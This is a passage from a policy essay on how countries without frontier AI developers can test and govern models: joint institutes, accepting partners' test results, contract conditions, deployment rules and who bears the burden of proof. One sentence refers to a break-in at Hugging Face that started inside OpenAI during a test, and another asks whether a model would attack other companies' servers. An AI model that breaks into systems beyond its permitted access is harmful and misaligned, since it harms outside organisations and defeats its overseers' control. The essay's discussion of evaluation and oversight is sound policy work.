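Like UK AISI, a shared institute would have no automatic right to access unreleased models. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, doubt that meaningful global coordination is possible while private companies hold the data on what models can do. The researchers expect such coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if states can build on existing institutions.

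That last condition is a reason to start early. A group of states could begin with open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission, and later bargain as a single large market for access to closed ones. They might eventually be able to test closed models remotely. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried a system with Anthropic and UK AISI that runs tests in a protected part of a chip. It is meant to hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the evaluator. So far the trials have involved only small AI systems that aren't in commercial use.

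#### Accepting each other's results

States can also share work without a joint institute by recognising one another's test results. If South Korea has tested a model's hacking abilities, Kenya can accept the result and spend its own money on testing the model in Kiswahili.

Two competent teams can get different scores from the same model, as the network found in its first joint exercise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Each result should therefore come with the exact model version, instructions, token budget and full logs.

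The country that receives the result can then check a random sample of the logs. If the original testers marked 10% of the answers incorrectly, a sample of 30 logs has about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. This check takes little effort and requires only people who can read a log critically.

Recognising a partner's results makes a state newly dependent on that partner, which might tone down a result under political pressure or stop publishing. States can limit the damage by recognising particular results instead of everything a partner produces, and by refusing any that arrive without logs. They should also stop relying on a result once the model changes. A tool called stampr-AI checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the API.

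An importing state could learn from a recognised result what a closed model did without its safeguards, provided that the partner had the access to test it that way. The partner would also need the developer's permission to share the logs, and a developer worried about leaks may refuse.

### Test conditions in public contracts

A government can set conditions on what it buys without a new AI law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit, at a stated assurance level, before they buy AI for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. They also recommend requiring frontier developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

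An importing state could add conditions of its own. For example, a contract for a hospital system could require the supplier to:

- identify the exact model and announce changes in advance
- give the hospital time to test each new version before patients use it
- let a named evaluator test a version without filters
- report serious incidents that other customers have had.

A large developer may not care about losing a contract with a small country. Joint purchasing would help, since a dozen health ministries with the same conditions are a much more attractive customer than one. The option of using an open-weight model also gives the ministries some bargaining power, even if they would prefer a closed one.

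But contracts have a narrower reach than laws. They don't cover the chatbots citizens use at home, and some frontier developers don't sell to governments at all. Brundage and colleagues see procurement as a starting point, partly because audits for government customers could reveal problems that also affect everyone else.

### Regulating use instead of models

Leicht thinks most states without a frontier developer shouldn't try to constrain frontier development. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, these states never had much influence over it, and trying to use that influence is now counterproductive. Rules for foreign technology companies used to work partly because they attracted little attention. But AI is now a major political issue, and the US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.

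Leicht also thinks that these countries' position is getting worse, because they suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains. Pursuing technological sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". He concludes that they should focus on how people and companies use AI.

There are good reasons to take this approach. A state already has authority over its banks, hospitals and ministries, and can order them to test an AI system, keep records and report failures. Each of these deployers can test its own application in detail and limit what an agent can access, whoever trained the model. Woodward and Rogoyski make the related point that much of the near-term risk depends on how people deploy and contain capable models.

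Schwab and colleagues answer that rules for users can't replace rules for developers. For example, a developer's choice of training data and safety training determines whether a model can produce sexual images of children. If it can, people may make the images in any country where they can access the model. A ban on this use lets the police act afterwards, but the model can still produce the images.

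They accept that a single country without a developer can't write a treaty that binds the leading companies. But it could help develop what a treaty would need, such as incident reporting and evaluation methods. It could also fill gaps in its own laws before states agree on which AI capabilities to ban. They concede that the published record can't yet settle whether Leicht is right, and their own mapping counts rules without measuring how well they work.

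Leicht is probably right that a small state should spend its next dollar on deployment rules, since it can enforce a rule for local hospitals but may not be able to enforce a demand to a Californian developer. But deployment rules would have done nothing about the break-in at Hugging Face, which started inside OpenAI during a test. A hospital regulator can find out how often a diagnostic tool is wrong, but not whether the underlying model would attack another company's servers, so the state would still need one of the other arrangements to test for that.

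### Who has to prove what?

A more basic objection is that letting developers release a model unless someone finds a danger puts the burden of proof on the public. Testers with little time and limited access have to show that the model is dangerous, while the company that profits from it can wait. A test that finds no danger proves little, but the release still goes ahead, so every shortage of staff, computing or access works in the developer's favour. More testers could even make matters worse if their names in a system card reassure people more than their results justify.

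Defenders of testing reply that it can equally support the opposite rule. Amodei's comparison with aviation implies that a developer should have to pass tests before it can sell a model. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, an audit starts from the company's own claims. At the higher levels, the company has to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

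Putting the burden of proof on developers would increase the need for independent evaluators, because someone has to judge the developers' evidence. A drug regulator without pharmacologists couldn't tell a sound trial from a misleading one.

This reply is convincing about the need for evaluators, but it doesn't describe current practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies often make claims too vague to verify and set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. The burden of proof would shift to developers only if a law or contract specified what they had to show and what would happen if they couldn't.

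The required standard of proof matters just as much. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. The EU's code of practice takes a more workable approach, requiring developers that can't find qualified outside evaluators to allow for the extra uncertainty. A regulator could apply the same principle to all missing evidence, for example by allowing a poorly tested model only a limited release. An importing state could do this in its contracts, by refusing to connect a system to patient records or power stations until the supplier had provided the missing tests.
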